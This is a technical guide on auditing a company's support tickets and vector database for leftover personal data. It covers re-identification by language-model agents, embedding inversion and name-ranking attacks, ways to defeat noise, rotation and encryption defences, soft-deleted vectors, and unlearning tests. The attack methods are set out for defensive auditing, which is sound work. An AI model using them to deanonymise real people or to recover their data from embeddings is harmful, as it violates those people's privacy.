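A person needs some patience to work through one ticket like this, and that effort used to protect most people in a large archive. The EDPB now considers that time and cost generally don't prevent the use of known re-identification techniques, and it expects AI agents to reduce both further.

Published experiments support this. The EDPB's opinion on AI models cites *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and others, who gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. These guesses don't name anyone, but they supply the kind of attributes that made the pharmacist easy to find. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Lermen, Paleka and others used language models to match pseudonymous profiles to other profiles of the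 same people. In the best case they found 68% of the matches, with 90% of their answers correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

These users had written far more than one repair request, so the rates would be lower for most tickets. A customer whose twelve tickets share a code is more like the users in those experiments, which is a good reason to drop such codes from the training data. Even at a low rate, many tickets could be traced to the people who wrote them. An agent that offered a name for only 1% of 200,000 tickets, and was right nine times in ten, would correctly identify who wrote 1,800 of them.

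The second number matters as much as the first. The EDPB describes an attack that correctly infers the salary of one employee in a large organisation, but gives the attacker no way to tell which of its many answers is right. The EDPB doesn't count this as a successful identification. An auditor who tests the tickets with an agent should therefore let the agent decline to answer, and record how often it is right when it is confident. The fairest subjects are staff or customers who have agreed to take part, because trying to identify real customers is a use of their personal data. The agent should have web access, since without it the pharmacist would be one of six.

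### Checking 3,000 tickets

However good the detectors are, somebody has to read a sample of the cleaned tickets. Suppose the company's reviewers read 3,000 tickets picked at random and find no missed identifiers. If p is the share of all cleaned tickets that contain a missed identifier, the chance of such a sample is (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.1%, as it was for 3,000 test messages without a bad reply, or about 200 of the 200,000 tickets. There may be far fewer, or none, but the company can't claim that there are none. Because the GDPR's test covers every person in the archive, a clean sample is only weak evidence that the archive is anonymous, though it is good evidence that the cleaning program works.

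Each miss found in the sample raises the bound, to about 0.16% (316 tickets) with one miss and about 0.21% (420 tickets) with two. Reviewers can also overlook identifiers. If they notice only 80% of the tickets that contain a missed identifier, a clean sample supports a bound of 0.125%, or 250 tickets. The company can estimate the share they notice by mixing some uncleaned tickets, unannounced, into the ones they review.

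At a minute per ticket, reviewers need 50 hours to read 3,000 tickets. To lower the bound to 20 tickets, they would have to read almost 30,000, which would take almost 500 hours.

### Separate samples for rare identifiers

A random sample mostly tests the program on common identifiers. Suppose 100 of the 200,000 tickets contain bank details and the program misses all of them. A sample of 3,000 would include 1.5 such tickets on average, and 22% of samples would include none. In those cases the company would report that at most 200 tickets contain a missed identifier, which would be true even though the bank details of all 100 customers were still in the archive.

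The solution is to sample each rare type separately. The company could search the raw tickets for words such as "refund" and "sort code" and check the cleaned version of every ticket it finds. The search should not use the same patterns as the cleaning program, or it will miss the same tickets. If the search finds too few tickets, the company can write invented ones with bank details and run them through the cleaning program. If the program cleans 300 of these without a miss, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type is 1%, compared with almost 10% for 30 tickets. Invented tickets tend to be tidier than real ones, so whoever writes them should copy the customers' typing errors.

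Each kind of text needs its own sample, as each kind of identifier does. A program that does well on typed English may fail on tickets in Welsh, transcripts of phone calls and text copied out of photographs.

If the company draws ten independent samples and makes a statement about each with 95% certainty, the chance that at least one statement is wrong can reach 40%. To be 95% sure of all ten, it needs about 99.5% certainty for each. For a sample of 300 tickets with no misses, this raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.8%.

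## Testing whether embeddings bring personal data back

Even if reviewers find no missed identifiers in 3,000 cleaned tickets, the boiler company's vector database may still reveal names that the cleaning program removed. The company may have computed the vectors from an earlier version of the text, so it has to test them as well.

### How personal data gets back in

The simplest way for personal data to come back is through a vector that the company computed before it cleaned the ticket. Suppose a program re-embeds the cleaned archive overnight and crashes after 180,000 tickets. The other 20,000 keep their old vectors, which still reflect the customers' names. The search works as before, so nobody has a reason to check the vectors.

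Names also return when cleaning misses them and the model embeds them with the rest of the ticket. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a program that sorts job applications, checked how well the program removed identifiers from 300 CVs. It removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. It could not detect names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". After a fix, it removed 96.6% of surnames.

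A ticket can still lead to a person after every identifier has been removed, as the pharmacist's did, and embeddings can speed up the search. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022) describes a model that embeds a document with some of its words masked and compares it with embedded profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. The paper uses the model to improve redaction, but an attacker could use the same method to find the person who best matches a redacted document.

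The fourth route is through the assistant, which retrieves an old ticket with a missed surname and repeats the surname in a draft reply that a busy member of staff sends. The ticket system files the reply under a different customer, and next year's training data includes it. A cleaning program that searches each ticket for that customer's own name won't find the surname. Text reconstructed from embeddings could enter the archive in the same way, and some of its details might be invented.

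### A procedure built from published tests

There appears to be no established standard for auditing whether embeddings reveal personal data. OWASP names embedding inversion as a risk and recommends access controls and logs, but its entry on vector weaknesses contains no test. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* lists tests for embedding manipulation and for inversion attacks. OWASP's *AI security testing* covers the general process, from defining the scope to retesting after a fix. GovTech Singapore suggests measures for leaks from text, models and applications, but no inversion test for text embeddings.

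An auditor therefore has to assemble a procedure from published experiments. The company shouldn't present the result as a certification, since another auditor could reasonably choose different attacks and a different pass mark.

### Linking each vector to its source

The audit starts with an inventory. For every vector, the company should be able to produce:

- the ticket number, and the passage if it splits long tickets;
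- a hash of the cleaned text;
- the version and settings of the cleaning program;
- the version of the embedding model, with any rounding or added noise;
- the date on which it computed the vector.

Counting the vectors can reveal some that have no current source. If the tickets should produce 230,000 passages and the database holds 231,400 vectors, at least 1,400 vectors have no current source. Some may come from tickets that the company thought it had deleted, and these need a separate check. Vectors created before the latest fix to the cleaning program also need attention, even if each has a source.

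### Embedding the cleaned text again

The auditor then embeds every cleaned ticket again with the recorded model version and compares the result with the stored vector. This costs a few dollars for 200,000 tickets, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

The two vectors may differ slightly even if the text is the same, because different hardware can add up numbers in a different order. To find out how much difference is normal, the auditor can embed one text n times and calculate

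σ² = Σ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖² / (d(n − 1))

where yⱼ is the j-th result, ȳ the average result and d the number of dimensions. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, use this formula to show how an attacker could measure noise that a company adds on purpose. Ten repeats of a 768-number embedding give σ with a standard error of under 1%. That figure assumes bell-shaped random noise. Rounding errors may behave differently, so the auditor should repeat the measurement with several texts and on more than one machine.

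Because of numerical error, two embeddings of the same text typically lie about σ√(2d) apart. If σ is 0.00001, this is about 0.0004. For vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. The sentence about the glass artist with the wrong birthday and birthplace had a similarity of 0.99 to the original, so the distance was 0.14, more than 300 times the numerical error. A single surname in a long ticket would cause a smaller shift, but it should usually still be detectable.

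| The stored vector matches | Likely explanation | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current cleaned ticket | The vector is up to date | Continue with the attacks below |
| The raw ticket, from a backup | The company embedded it before cleaning | Replace it and check others from the same date |
| An earlier cleaned version | Someone corrected the text but not the vector | Replace it |
| None of these | Another model version, different splitting, added noise or a planted vector | Check whether vectors from the same date differ in the same way |

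If the database rounds its vectors to save space, the auditor should round the new ones the same way before comparing them. A match doesn't rule out identifiers that the cleaning missed.

### Attacking the vectors

The next step is to attack a random sample of vectors, with separate samples for rare identifiers. Inversion is a good first attack because it can turn up details that nobody thought to look for. However, a quick attempt can greatly understate how much personal data is recoverable. When Morris and colleagues attacked embeddings of hospital notes, a single guess contained the full name in 10.8% of cases, and repeated correction raised that to 89.2%.

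A thorough attempt to recover personal data from embeddings takes days. Elaasar and Lopes spent about 62 hours on five workstation GPUs training the two networks they used against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The auditor should score names, addresses, dates and illnesses separately, because a general word-overlap score can hide whether any of them were recovered.

Ranking candidate names takes less computation than inversion because it needs no training. The auditor takes a cleaned ticket and replaces "[NAME]" with each of 1,000 surnames, made up of the right one and 999 that are about as common. The auditor then embeds the 1,000 versions and ranks them by similarity to the stored vector. If the vectors contain no trace of the surnames, the right one should rank in the top ten for about ten tickets out of 1,000. If it does so for 80, the vectors probably reveal names, even if inversion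 never recovered one.

Attribute prediction covers details such as sex or illness. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) recovered the patient's sex from 88% of unprotected embeddings of hospital notes and the disease from 70%, in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*. To compare such figures with a baseline, GovTech Singapore recommends reporting *adversary advantage*, the attack's accuracy minus the attribute's base rate. If half the patients are women, guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 88% is an advantage of 38 percentage points. For a rare attribute, the fair baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If 3% of tickets mention an illness, a program that always answers "no illness" is right 97% of the time without using the embeddings.

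Finally, the auditor tries to match vectors to outside records. For the pharmacist's ticket, the auditor would embed the public notices of local pharmacies and look for the tickets with the closest vectors. High similarity alone is weak evidence of a match, so the auditor has to confirm each one and count the wrong ones. As with tests on cleaned text, it is fairest to test on people who have agreed to take part.

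### Controls

An attack may recover nothing because it is weak. To check for this, the auditor plants invented tickets with known names and runs each one through the system twice, once with cleaning and once without. If the attack can't recover names from the uncleaned versions, its failure on the cleaned ones isn't evidence of safety. Morris and colleagues used hospital notes with invented names, so they too knew which names the attack should recover.

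The inverter also has to be trained on text similar to the text being tested. Wang and colleagues trained one on web passages, search questions and community questions. Without noise, it scored 87 out of 100 for word overlap on similar texts but 43 on news articles. The articles were longer, which probably explains part of the drop. For the boiler company, the auditor could train the inverter on older tickets, and should keep all of a test customer's tickets out of the training data. Otherwise the inverter might print a name it had memorised rather than recovered from the vector.

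Guessing the personal data without the vector shows how much an attacker could work out from other information. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) used a language model to fill in hidden words from the rest of the sentence, and its guesses were often plausible even when wrong. The auditor should give this guesser everything else the attacker would have, such as the cleaned text and a customer list. A Welsh surname may be a good guess for a ticket about a farm in Gwynedd, even if the surname never influenced the vector. The auditor can also give the inverter the vector of a different ticket. Any names it still gets right can't have come from the original ticket's vector.

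The last control repeats the test with one person's records removed, following the EDPB's comparison. The auditor rebuilds the test database and retrains the inverter without anything about the head teacher, then checks whether the attack can still infer the operation in March. With an off-the-shelf embedding model, the other vectors stay the same because each depends only on its own text. If the company fine-tuned the embedding model on its tickets, the auditor has to retrain that model too.

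### Recovering a name in 12% of cases, or 9% without the vector

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 tickets. The attack names the right customer in 120 of them (12%) with the vector and in 90 (9%) without it. It is right both with and without the vector on 80 tickets, only with it on 40, and only without it on ten.

Only the 50 tickets on which the versions differ are evidence about the vector. If the vector made no difference, each version would be equally likely to do better on any of them. A fair coin gives at least 40 heads in 50 tosses about once in 80,000 attempts, so the vectors almost certainly help to reveal names.

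With 100 tickets and the same percentages, the attack would be right 12 times with the vector and nine times without it. The two versions might differ on five tickets, with the attack right on four of them only with the vector and on one only without it. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in five tosses 19% of the time, so this result could easily be luck.

If b is the number of tickets that only the version with the vector gets right, c the number that only the other version gets right, and n the number tested, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

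(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

| Tickets tested | Right with the vector | Right without it | Difference, 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 | 9 | −1.3 to 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 120 | 90 | 1.6 to 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 900 | 2.6 to 3.4 points |

A test of 100 tickets can't rule out a difference of 7.3 points, which would affect more than 14,000 of the company's 200,000 tickets, so the first row doesn't show that the vectors are safe. With 1,000 tickets, the estimate is a net 6,000 extra names across the archive, with a range of roughly 3,300 to 8,700, if the sample is representative.

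Testing both versions on the same tickets makes the result more precise. If the auditor had used 1,000 tickets for one version and a different 1,000 for the other, the interval would have been 0.3 to 5.7 points.

Someone with the cleaned text and the customer list can name 9% of the customers. Protecting the vectors won't prevent that, so the company has to clean those tickets better.

As in the tests on cleaned text, the auditor should also record how often the attack is right when it is most confident. If 45 of its 50 most confident answers are correct names, the company has a serious leak, even if the attack's average accuracy is low.

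### Added noise

If the company tries to protect its vectors, the auditor should repeat the attacks with an attacker who knows about the protection. The most common method is to add random noise to each vector. Wang and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per number, which earlier work had found makes inversion much less effective but barely affects search.

On embeddings from GTR-base, ordinary Vec2Text scored 87 for word overlap without added noise and 50 with it. Training Vec2Text on noisy vectors raised the second score to 58. The score stayed low because each correction compares a noisy target with a noisy guess, and the two errors combine to a typical distance of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one. When Wang and colleagues removed some of the noise first, the score rose to 77. This attack still scored 72 when the noise was twice as strong.

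Their attacker never sees a clean vector from which to learn this. If y is a noisy vector and h(y) the denoiser's output, the denoiser's average squared error equals the average of

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where div h(y) measures how strongly the output follows small changes in the input. An attacker can calculate or estimate every term from noisy vectors alone and train the denoiser to make the total small.

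More noise gives better protection but makes the search worse. Tsai and colleagues measured both effects on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. The table shows their results for noise of equal strength in every direction.

| Noise setting (ε) | Sensitive words recovered | Search score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 77% | 33.6 |
| 40 | 69% | 33.5 |
| 20 | 56% | 32.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 21.7 |
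| 5 | 13% | 10.6 |

At an ε of 20, the search score drops by about 4%, but the attack still recovers more than half of the sensitive words. Cutting recovery to 35% lowers the search score by about a third. None of the attacks in these tests included a denoising step, so an attacker who adds one might recover more.

With this ε, one text can make a given result at most e^(ε × distance) times as likely as another text does, where distance is how far apart their embeddings are. At an ε of 10 and a distance of 0.5, that limit is e⁵, or about 148. Because the limit depends on distance, this ε isn't comparable with the one for private training.

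Tsai and colleagues also tried adding more noise to the numbers in an embedding that vary most with a chosen kind of information. On hospital notes, this cut recovery of the patient's sex to 28%, compared with 43% when adding equal noise to every number at the same ε. But someone has to choose which information to protect. When the researchers chose city names, recovery of those names fell by 70%, while recovery of unrelated words fell by only 15%. A company that protected names and addresses this way might therefore do little to hide a job title such as "head teacher".

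Protection can also change which attack works best. On another dataset, Vec2Text recovered 60% of the sensitive words without protection, and a simpler program that predicts individual words recovered 53%. With the targeted noise at an ε of 5, Vec2Text recovered 4% and the simpler program 18%. An auditor who tests protected vectors only with the attack that was strongest without protection could therefore report about a quarter of the real leak.

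### Transformed vectors

A company can also rotate all its vectors with a secret matrix. A rotation leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the search works as before if the company rotates each query in the same way. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), a secret rotation cut the reconstruction score from 0.207 to 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.215 after the attacker read the matrix from the server's configuration and reversed the rotation. If the company keeps the matrix on the same server as the vectors, a thief may get both.

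An attacker may not need to steal the matrix. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested three published transformations and a combination of two of them. Some of these give each access group its own transformation, so that a search by one group doesn't return another group's documents. Without access control, every test query returned at least one forbidden document, and with the transformations none did. Search quality fell only slightly, with at least 91% of the top ten results staying the same.

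However, an attacker with 200 to 400 original vectors and their transformed versions could use a least-squares calculation like ALGEN's to reverse the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the original top ten results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also construct queries that retrieved another group's documents. Nouyep and colleagues assume that a user gets these pairs by colluding with the hosting firm, which is a demanding condition. A single customer's tickets would rarely supply enough pairs, but all the tickets from one region might.

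The hosting firm can learn which records belong together without any pairs. Simple clustering recovered the access groups almost perfectly, because each group's transformation puts its vectors in a different region. If the company had a separate group for customers in debt, the host could see which records were in it, though not what the group represented.

In *Eguard*, Liu, Yao and colleagues train a neural network to transform embeddings to remove the wording but keep what certain tasks need. Their attack recovered over 90% of tokens from most unprotected embeddings and about 4% after the transformation, while performance on the tasks stayed above 98% of its original level. They also report that the method withstands attackers who know about it. The main tests used an inverter built on GPT-2, an old language model, so an auditor should repeat them with an inverter that corrects its guesses.

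A low token score doesn't rule out the other attacks. Anyone who can run candidate texts through the same embedding model and transformation can compare the results with a stored vector. If the vectors still work for finding tickets about an illness, an attacker may be able to use them to identify which tickets mention one.

In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) replace a document's vector with the vectors of several questions that the document could answer, written by a language model. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1, inversion scored 0.27 on average, or 0.34 when the attacker knew the method, and the search worked about as well as without protection. This would suit repair advice, since "How do I clear fault code 119?" identifies nobody. But the language model could copy a surname missed in cleaning, or a phrase like "the island's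 only school", into a question, so the company should clean the questions too.

### Access control and encrypted search

Permission checks don't change the vectors, so they don't protect a stolen copy, but they can improve the search. In Nouyep and colleagues' tests on medical documents, filtering by permission before ranking raised the share of relevant permitted documents in the top ten from 28% to 44%, because forbidden documents no longer took up places. GovTech Singapore recommends testing such checks with canaries and expects a success rate of 0% for accounts without permission.

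Encryption can hide vectors from the hosting firm while still letting it search them. One kind keeps enough distance information for the server to rank the results. In Nouyep and colleagues' tests, it preserved 96–97% of the top ten results, but, as with the other transformations, an attacker could reverse it with 300 to 400 pairs.

Even if the vectors stay secret, the server may see which record numbers each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, used only these numbers to infer what the records were about. They gave each pair of records a weight:

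weight = searches that return both / searches that return at least one

If three searches return at least one of tickets 5 and 6, and two of those return both, the weight between the tickets is 2/3. Tickets on the same subject tend to have high weights between them, so they form groups. The attacker then needs a little outside knowledge to name the groups.

When Zhang and colleagues knew the categories of 1% of the records, they labelled between 28% and 84% of records correctly across four datasets. On one dataset of news articles, they labelled 67% correctly when they knew only how common each category was. A host could use this method to find the boiler company's tickets about unpaid bills without decrypting any of them. Some encrypted systems also hide which records the server returns, but they need more computation and network traffic.

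### What to record, and when to test again

An audit report should let someone else repeat the test. It should identify the exact copy of the database, the cleaning program and the embedding model, and describe how the auditor chose the tickets. For each attack, it should give the training data, the number of correction rounds, the attacker's access to keys, and the time and money spent. It should give separate results for each type of identifier, with and without the vector, along with the number of tickets, the interval and the result on the planted records. If the company uses a protection, the report should also give its settings and the search quality before and after. It should also list the attacks that the auditor left out.

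The report should list ticket numbers instead of the recovered names, and the auditor should delete the reconstructions after checking them. Otherwise, the audit itself will create a new set of personal data.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New embedding model, or a different way of splitting tickets | All of them |
| New version of the cleaning program | Clean and embed the tickets again, compare the vectors, then repeat the attacks |
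| New kind of text, such as call transcripts | All attacks, on a separate sample |
| New information stored beside the vectors, or a new public source | Matching to outside records |
| New host, or new people with access | Permission checks, and attacks with the access they now have |
| Changed noise, transformation or encryption | All attacks, and search quality |
| A stronger published attack | That attack, on the same sample as before |

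Changing the database software can matter as much as changing the model. One transformation that Nouyep and colleagues tested worked well with the distance measure it was designed for. With the same setting in a database that uses cosine similarity, it still kept the access groups apart, but the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell to 2%.

The company should also check whether it adds fresh random noise each time it re-embeds a ticket, because a thief with several backups can average the versions. Averaging nine copies of a vector reduces the noise to a third, so protection that passed a test on one copy may fail once old backups accumulate.

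## Checking that deleted embeddings are gone

Suppose the head teacher asks the boiler company to delete the ticket about the operation. European law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions (the company may have to keep the invoice for tax purposes). A member of staff deletes the ticket, searches for it, finds nothing and replies that the data is gone. The data may still be there, because many vector databases hide deleted records without removing their embeddings from the file.

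### Why the numbers stay in the file

Comparing a question with all 200,000 vectors is slow, so many vector databases search a graph instead. The most common type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to some of its close neighbours. A search starts at one vector, moves to the neighbour closest to the question, and repeats until no neighbour is closer than the current vector.

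Searches therefore also use each vector to reach others. If the head teacher's ticket were the only link between the other island tickets and the rest of the graph, removing it would make those tickets unreachable. To prevent this, the database would have to find every vector that links to the deleted one and give each a new neighbour, which is slow. Most databases instead mark the record as deleted, which engineers call *soft deletion*. Searches still pass through the record but leave it out of the results.

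Ordinary text search works similarly. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, a widely used search library, marks documents as deleted and frees their space only when it merges files. If the company also offers keyword search, the head teacher's words may remain in a second index.

### One request, many copies

| Where the data is | What deletion can leave behind | What to check |
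| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket archive | Training exports, and the same details in other tickets | Search all of them for those details |
| Vector index | The vector, marked as deleted | Read the index file directly |
| Caches | Saved search results and replies | Confirm that the company cleared them after the deletion |
| Backups | Everything, as it was on earlier dates | Expiry dates, and a trial restore |
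| Fine-tuned model | Whatever the weights learned from the ticket | Training records, then leak tests |

An empty search result is weak evidence for the second row and no evidence for the last two. The search would also return nothing if the database had only marked the ticket as deleted, or if a permission filter had hidden it.

The search vendor Mixpeek points out that caches usually store results under the question, so the company can't look up which entries contain the ticket. The usual solution is to give the index a version number and discard every cached result from an earlier version.

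### What the researchers recovered

In June 2026, *Ghost Vectors* reported a test of soft deletion. The researchers embedded 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, and loaded the vectors into ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate. They deleted 500 records, then examined the files on disk, as a thief or a hosting firm's employee might.

In ChromaDB, which gave the clearest result, queries returned nothing for the deleted records, but the database folder was as large as before. A library that reads the index file returned all 500 vectors, almost identical to the originals. The researchers ran Vec2Text on these vectors and got an average ROUGE-L (word overlap in order) of 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectors from a backup gave the same score.

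The paper compares this with a score of 0.000 for "hard deletion", but for that test the researchers encrypted the vectors and discarded the key instead of removing them. A fairer baseline is 0.073, Vec2Text's score after the researchers added so much noise that the vectors no longer resembled the originals. That score is above zero because fluent English shares some words with almost any article.

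The attack on 98 biographies of living people recovered 25.5% of person names, 46.4% of places, 44.7% of affiliations such as nationality, and 6.2% of organisations. If each biography counted as one name, the margin of sampling error for person names would be about 9 percentage points. The reconstructions as a whole were poor, with a BERTScore (a measure of similarity in meaning) of 0.585, slightly below the 0.606 for unrelated Wikipedia phrases.

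To check that the details came from the deleted vectors, the researchers picked the 50 deleted records with the most unusual names and places, none of which appeared in the remaining records. They recovered such details from nine of the 50, or 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 31%. These details could not have come from the remaining records, but the inverter, Vec2Text, could have reproduced them from its training data, since Morris and colleagues had trained it on Wikipedia. The control with another record's vector would have tested for this.

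The medical results depended heavily on the type of text.

| Text | Records | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated patient histories | 1,000 | 0.290 | Age and sex, 100% |
| Short records with invented details | 1,000 | 0.085 | Sex 73.4%, surname 49.9%, diagnosis 28.0%, date of birth 0% |
| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | 0.005–0.009 | Almost nothing |

Programs that invent records tend to repeat sentence patterns and draw names from fixed lists, which probably makes the text easier to recover. On the real notes, the attack nearly failed. Further training on 43,324 medical texts raised the score to 0.077 according to the paper's results, or 0.052 in its discussion. A wider search for the best wording then gave 0.232, but only on "retained records", and the researchers don't explain how they chose these. They argue that the vectors were still on disk and that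 a better inverter might read them later. This is a good reason to remove the vectors, but the experiment doesn't show that a thief could read such notes today.

The researchers also claim that an attacker doesn't need to know the embedding model. They compared the reconstructed texts with the originals using three other embedding models, and ROUGE-L was 0.190 each time. The score had to be the same because ROUGE-L doesn't use an embedding model. When they attacked OpenAI embeddings, the score was 0.020.

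### How much the other two databases add

The FAISS index in the test has no delete function, and the researchers got an error when they tried to delete vectors. The 500 "deleted" vectors were therefore still live, and the researchers had only labeled them as deleted. They read these vectors back and reconstructed text from them with a score of 0.167. This shows that a company can't erase a single record from such an index, but not that FAISS reports deletions that didn't happen.

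The researchers couldn't extract vectors from Weaviate's files. Disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions, so they inferred that the vectors remained. This is weak evidence because a database can write deletion marks first and free the space later. ChromaDB was the only database shown to accept a deletion and return nothing when queried, yet still hold an intact vector from which text could be reconstructed.

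### When databases remove a deleted vector

According to the current FAISS documentation, the HNSW index doesn't support removing vectors because that would destroy the graph. To delete vectors, the owner has to build a new index without them.

Chroma's *Maintenance* describes a command that rebuilds the index of a local database. Unless it is rebuilt, the index grows without limit by design, according to *HNSW index pruning*, an open feature request by tazarov. By default, the command also keeps a backup of the old index, so a company could erase the head teacher's vector from the index and still have a copy. The distributed version of Chroma periodically writes new versions of the index, and an auditor should ask when the operator deletes the old ones.

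Qdrant stores vectors in segments. It first marks records as deleted, then rebuilds a segment without them once their share passes a threshold, which is 0.2 in an example configuration from Qdrant. If the company's 200,000 tickets filled eight equal segments, one segment would need 5,000 deletions to reach that threshold. A customer who erased twelve tickets would fall far short of that, so the deleted vectors could remain for years.

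Weaviate cleans up its HNSW index every 300 seconds by default. *Ghost Vectors* doesn't mention waiting for this cleanup. Even after it runs, disk use doesn't reliably show whether embeddings are gone. A reply in the forum thread *Storage Size Not Reducing After Deleting Content Chunks in Weaviate* warns that clearing the deletion marks doesn't free the space immediately. In *Volume and objects size going up instead of down*, the user afstkla reported no drop in disk use two days after deleting more than half of a database's objects.

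### What the European guidance requires

*Ghost Vectors* cites EDPB guidelines for the rules that erasure must be "verifiable and irreversible" and must extend to backups. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) contain neither rule. They cover requests for search engines to remove links from the results for a person's name. They state that the data normally remains in the search engine's index and cache afterwards, so they are a poor authority for a duty to erase an index.

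In the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable. When it isn't, the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. It should also verify that it has erased the data and be able to demonstrate this. These recommendations are non-binding, and the EDPB hasn't yet explained how quickly organisations must remove data from backups.

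The authorities also found organisations that hid part of the data and called it erasure, which falls short of what the GDPR requires.

### Rebuilding the index and expiring backups

A rebuild copies only the live vectors into a new file. The timings in *Ghost Vectors* imply that rebuilding an index of 100,000 vectors takes a few minutes at most, so the boiler company could do it every night. It would then have to securely delete the old file and any automatic copies, because ordinary deletion can leave the contents on the disk.

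A rebuild doesn't affect earlier backups. Suppose the company deletes the ticket on March 3 and keeps each nightly backup for 35 days. The last backup with the ticket, from March 2, expires on April 6. If the server fails on March 20 and the company restores the backup from February 28, the ticket comes back. The company therefore needs to keep a list of erased ticket numbers separate from the backups and use it to delete those tickets again before staff or the assistant can use the restored system. Yearly archives and copies at a hosting firm need their own expiry dates.

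### Destroying the key

Encryption offers a way to erase copies that the company can't easily reach. With a secret key k, a program turns a vector v into an encrypted version c:

c = Enc(k, v)

Without the key, an encrypted vector looks like random data, and a better inversion method won't help recover the text. If the company gives each customer a separate key and encrypts every stored copy, it can erase all of a customer's vectors by destroying that customer's 32-byte key. A normal search needs unencrypted vectors, so the working index still has to hold them in memory. The company also has to encrypt or delete the text stored beside each vector.

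This fails if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key store or in the server's memory, because anyone with k can recover v exactly. *Ghost Vectors* warns that SQLite, a common small database, has its own form of soft deletion. It marks a deleted row as free space, and the key stays readable there until something overwrites it. *Ghost Vectors* recommends dedicated hardware for keys.

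In the paper's version, the program encrypts a customer's vectors only when the deletion request arrives, then discards the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero. It doesn't protect unencrypted vectors in older backups. The paper calls rebuilding ineffective because an attacker might have copied the file beforehand. An earlier copy would also defeat key destruction, but the paper tests that method against an attacker who arrives afterwards.

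The encrypted vectors also stay in the graph as meaningless points. With those points in place, the search found 90.4% of the correct top ten results in the tests, so the company would still need to rebuild the index from time to time. The program signs a record of the customer, the old and new key numbers and the time. The signature proves that the company logged the event, but not that every copy of the key is gone.

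### A test with planted tickets

An auditor can test the whole procedure with invented records:

1. Plant 20 tickets from invented customers with unusual names, and save their vectors. Ask the assistant about them so that they enter any caches, and wait for the next backup.
2. Request the erasure of ten through the normal procedure, without telling the staff that it is a test.
3. Search for all 20. Only the ten live tickets should appear.
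4. Copy the index files and look for all 20 vectors in them.
5. Repeat step 4 after the next cleanup or rebuild.
6. Restore the earlier backup on an isolated machine, following the company's own procedure, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
7. Search the caches, logs, training exports and keyword index for the ten erased names.

The ten live tickets are the control. If the auditor can't find their vectors in the files either, the reading method doesn't work, and failing to find the deleted vectors doesn't show that they are gone. For a format that no tool can read, the auditor can search for the raw bytes. A vector of 1,024 four-byte numbers takes up 4,096 bytes, and even a short stretch of them is very unlikely to occur elsewhere by chance. This search won't work if the database compresses or encrypts its vectors. Compression doesn't erase them, though. In *Ghost Vectors*, vectors with eight bits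 per number still gave a score of 0.193.

If the company erases vectors by destroying their encryption keys, the auditor should also collect every copy of the key store and try to decrypt the ten erased vectors. Search speed is not a usable test because removing vectors completely has little effect on it. In one experiment in *Ghost Vectors*, the search time fell from 34.8 to 33.3 millionths of a second, a difference that network delays would normally hide.

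### What retraining and unlearning can show

Erasing the ticket from the database doesn't change the assistant's weights. The surest remedy is to train a new assistant from the base model on an archive without the ticket. If the training log records the dataset's hash, and the ticket isn't in that dataset, the ticket can't have influenced the new weights directly. It could still have influenced them indirectly through replies that the old assistant drafted, which may now be in the archive. The company must also delete the old adapter and any versions it saved during training.

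Retraining after every request is expensive, so the company might do it once a quarter. *Unlearning* methods instead adjust the existing weights to reduce the influence of chosen examples. For large language models, there is generally no proof that the influence is gone, so the company relies on tests. The best baseline for these tests is a model that was never trained on the examples.

Canaries make this comparison possible without a second model. Suppose the company trained on 100 canaries, tries to unlearn 50 of them, and has 50 more that it never used. In a model that never saw a canary, its rank among the candidates is random, which gives an average exposure of

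1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

For 50 canaries, the average should fall within about 0.4 of this in 95% of tests. If the unlearned canaries average 4, the model still retains them. If they average 0.2, the method has pushed the planted numbers towards the bottom of the ranking, which is also a trace, because a model that had never been trained on them would be unlikely to rank them so low on average. The 50 canaries that the company kept should still have high exposure, or the test may be too weak to detect memorisation.

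Even if the canaries give a good result, the model may still retain the head teacher's ticket, so the auditor should test for the ticket separately with extraction and membership tests. These tests can also miss something, as Che and colleagues showed with a model they built to hide a memorised text. After unlearning, the company can therefore tell the head teacher only that its tests found no trace of the ticket, whereas after retraining it can say that it trained the new assistant without it.
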